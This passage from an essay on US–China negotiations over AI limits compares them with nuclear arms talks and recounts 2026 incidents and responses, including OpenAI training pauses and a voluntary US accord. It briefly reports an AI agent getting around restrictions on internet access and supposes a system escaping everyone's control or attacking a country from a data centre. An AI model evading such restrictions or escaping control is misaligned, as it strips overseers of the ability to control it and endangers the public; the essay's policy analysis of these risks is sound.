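A shared fear of losing control of AI might bring the two countries together. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. In 2023, prominent AI researchers and executives from both countries signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit either government, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried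 enough to agree to a halt.

Incentives also depend on what each government fears, so two governments could both truthfully say they are afraid of AI and still have reasons to act differently. A government that fears losing control of its own systems gains from slowing down, even if the other side cheats a little, while one that mainly fears its rival will develop advanced AI first has a reason to speed up.

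Serious incidents could increase the downsides of waiting, and the response to those in 2026 gives some evidence of whether they do. OpenAI reacted more strongly than governments did. In August, it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned release of a new model, according to Reuters.

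The American government chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the main international result was the US–China channel. As after Chernobyl, governments addressed warnings before limits, but this time they adopted no treaty.

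These incidents did far less damage than Chernobyl, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster. But the negotiators of 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they still failed to agree. The response would depend largely on whom governments blamed. If a system escaped everyone's control, the United States and China might treat it as a common enemy, as the Security Council treated al-Qaeda in 2001. If it attacked one of them from a data centre in the other, the victim might see this as an act of aggression, and the talks could end.
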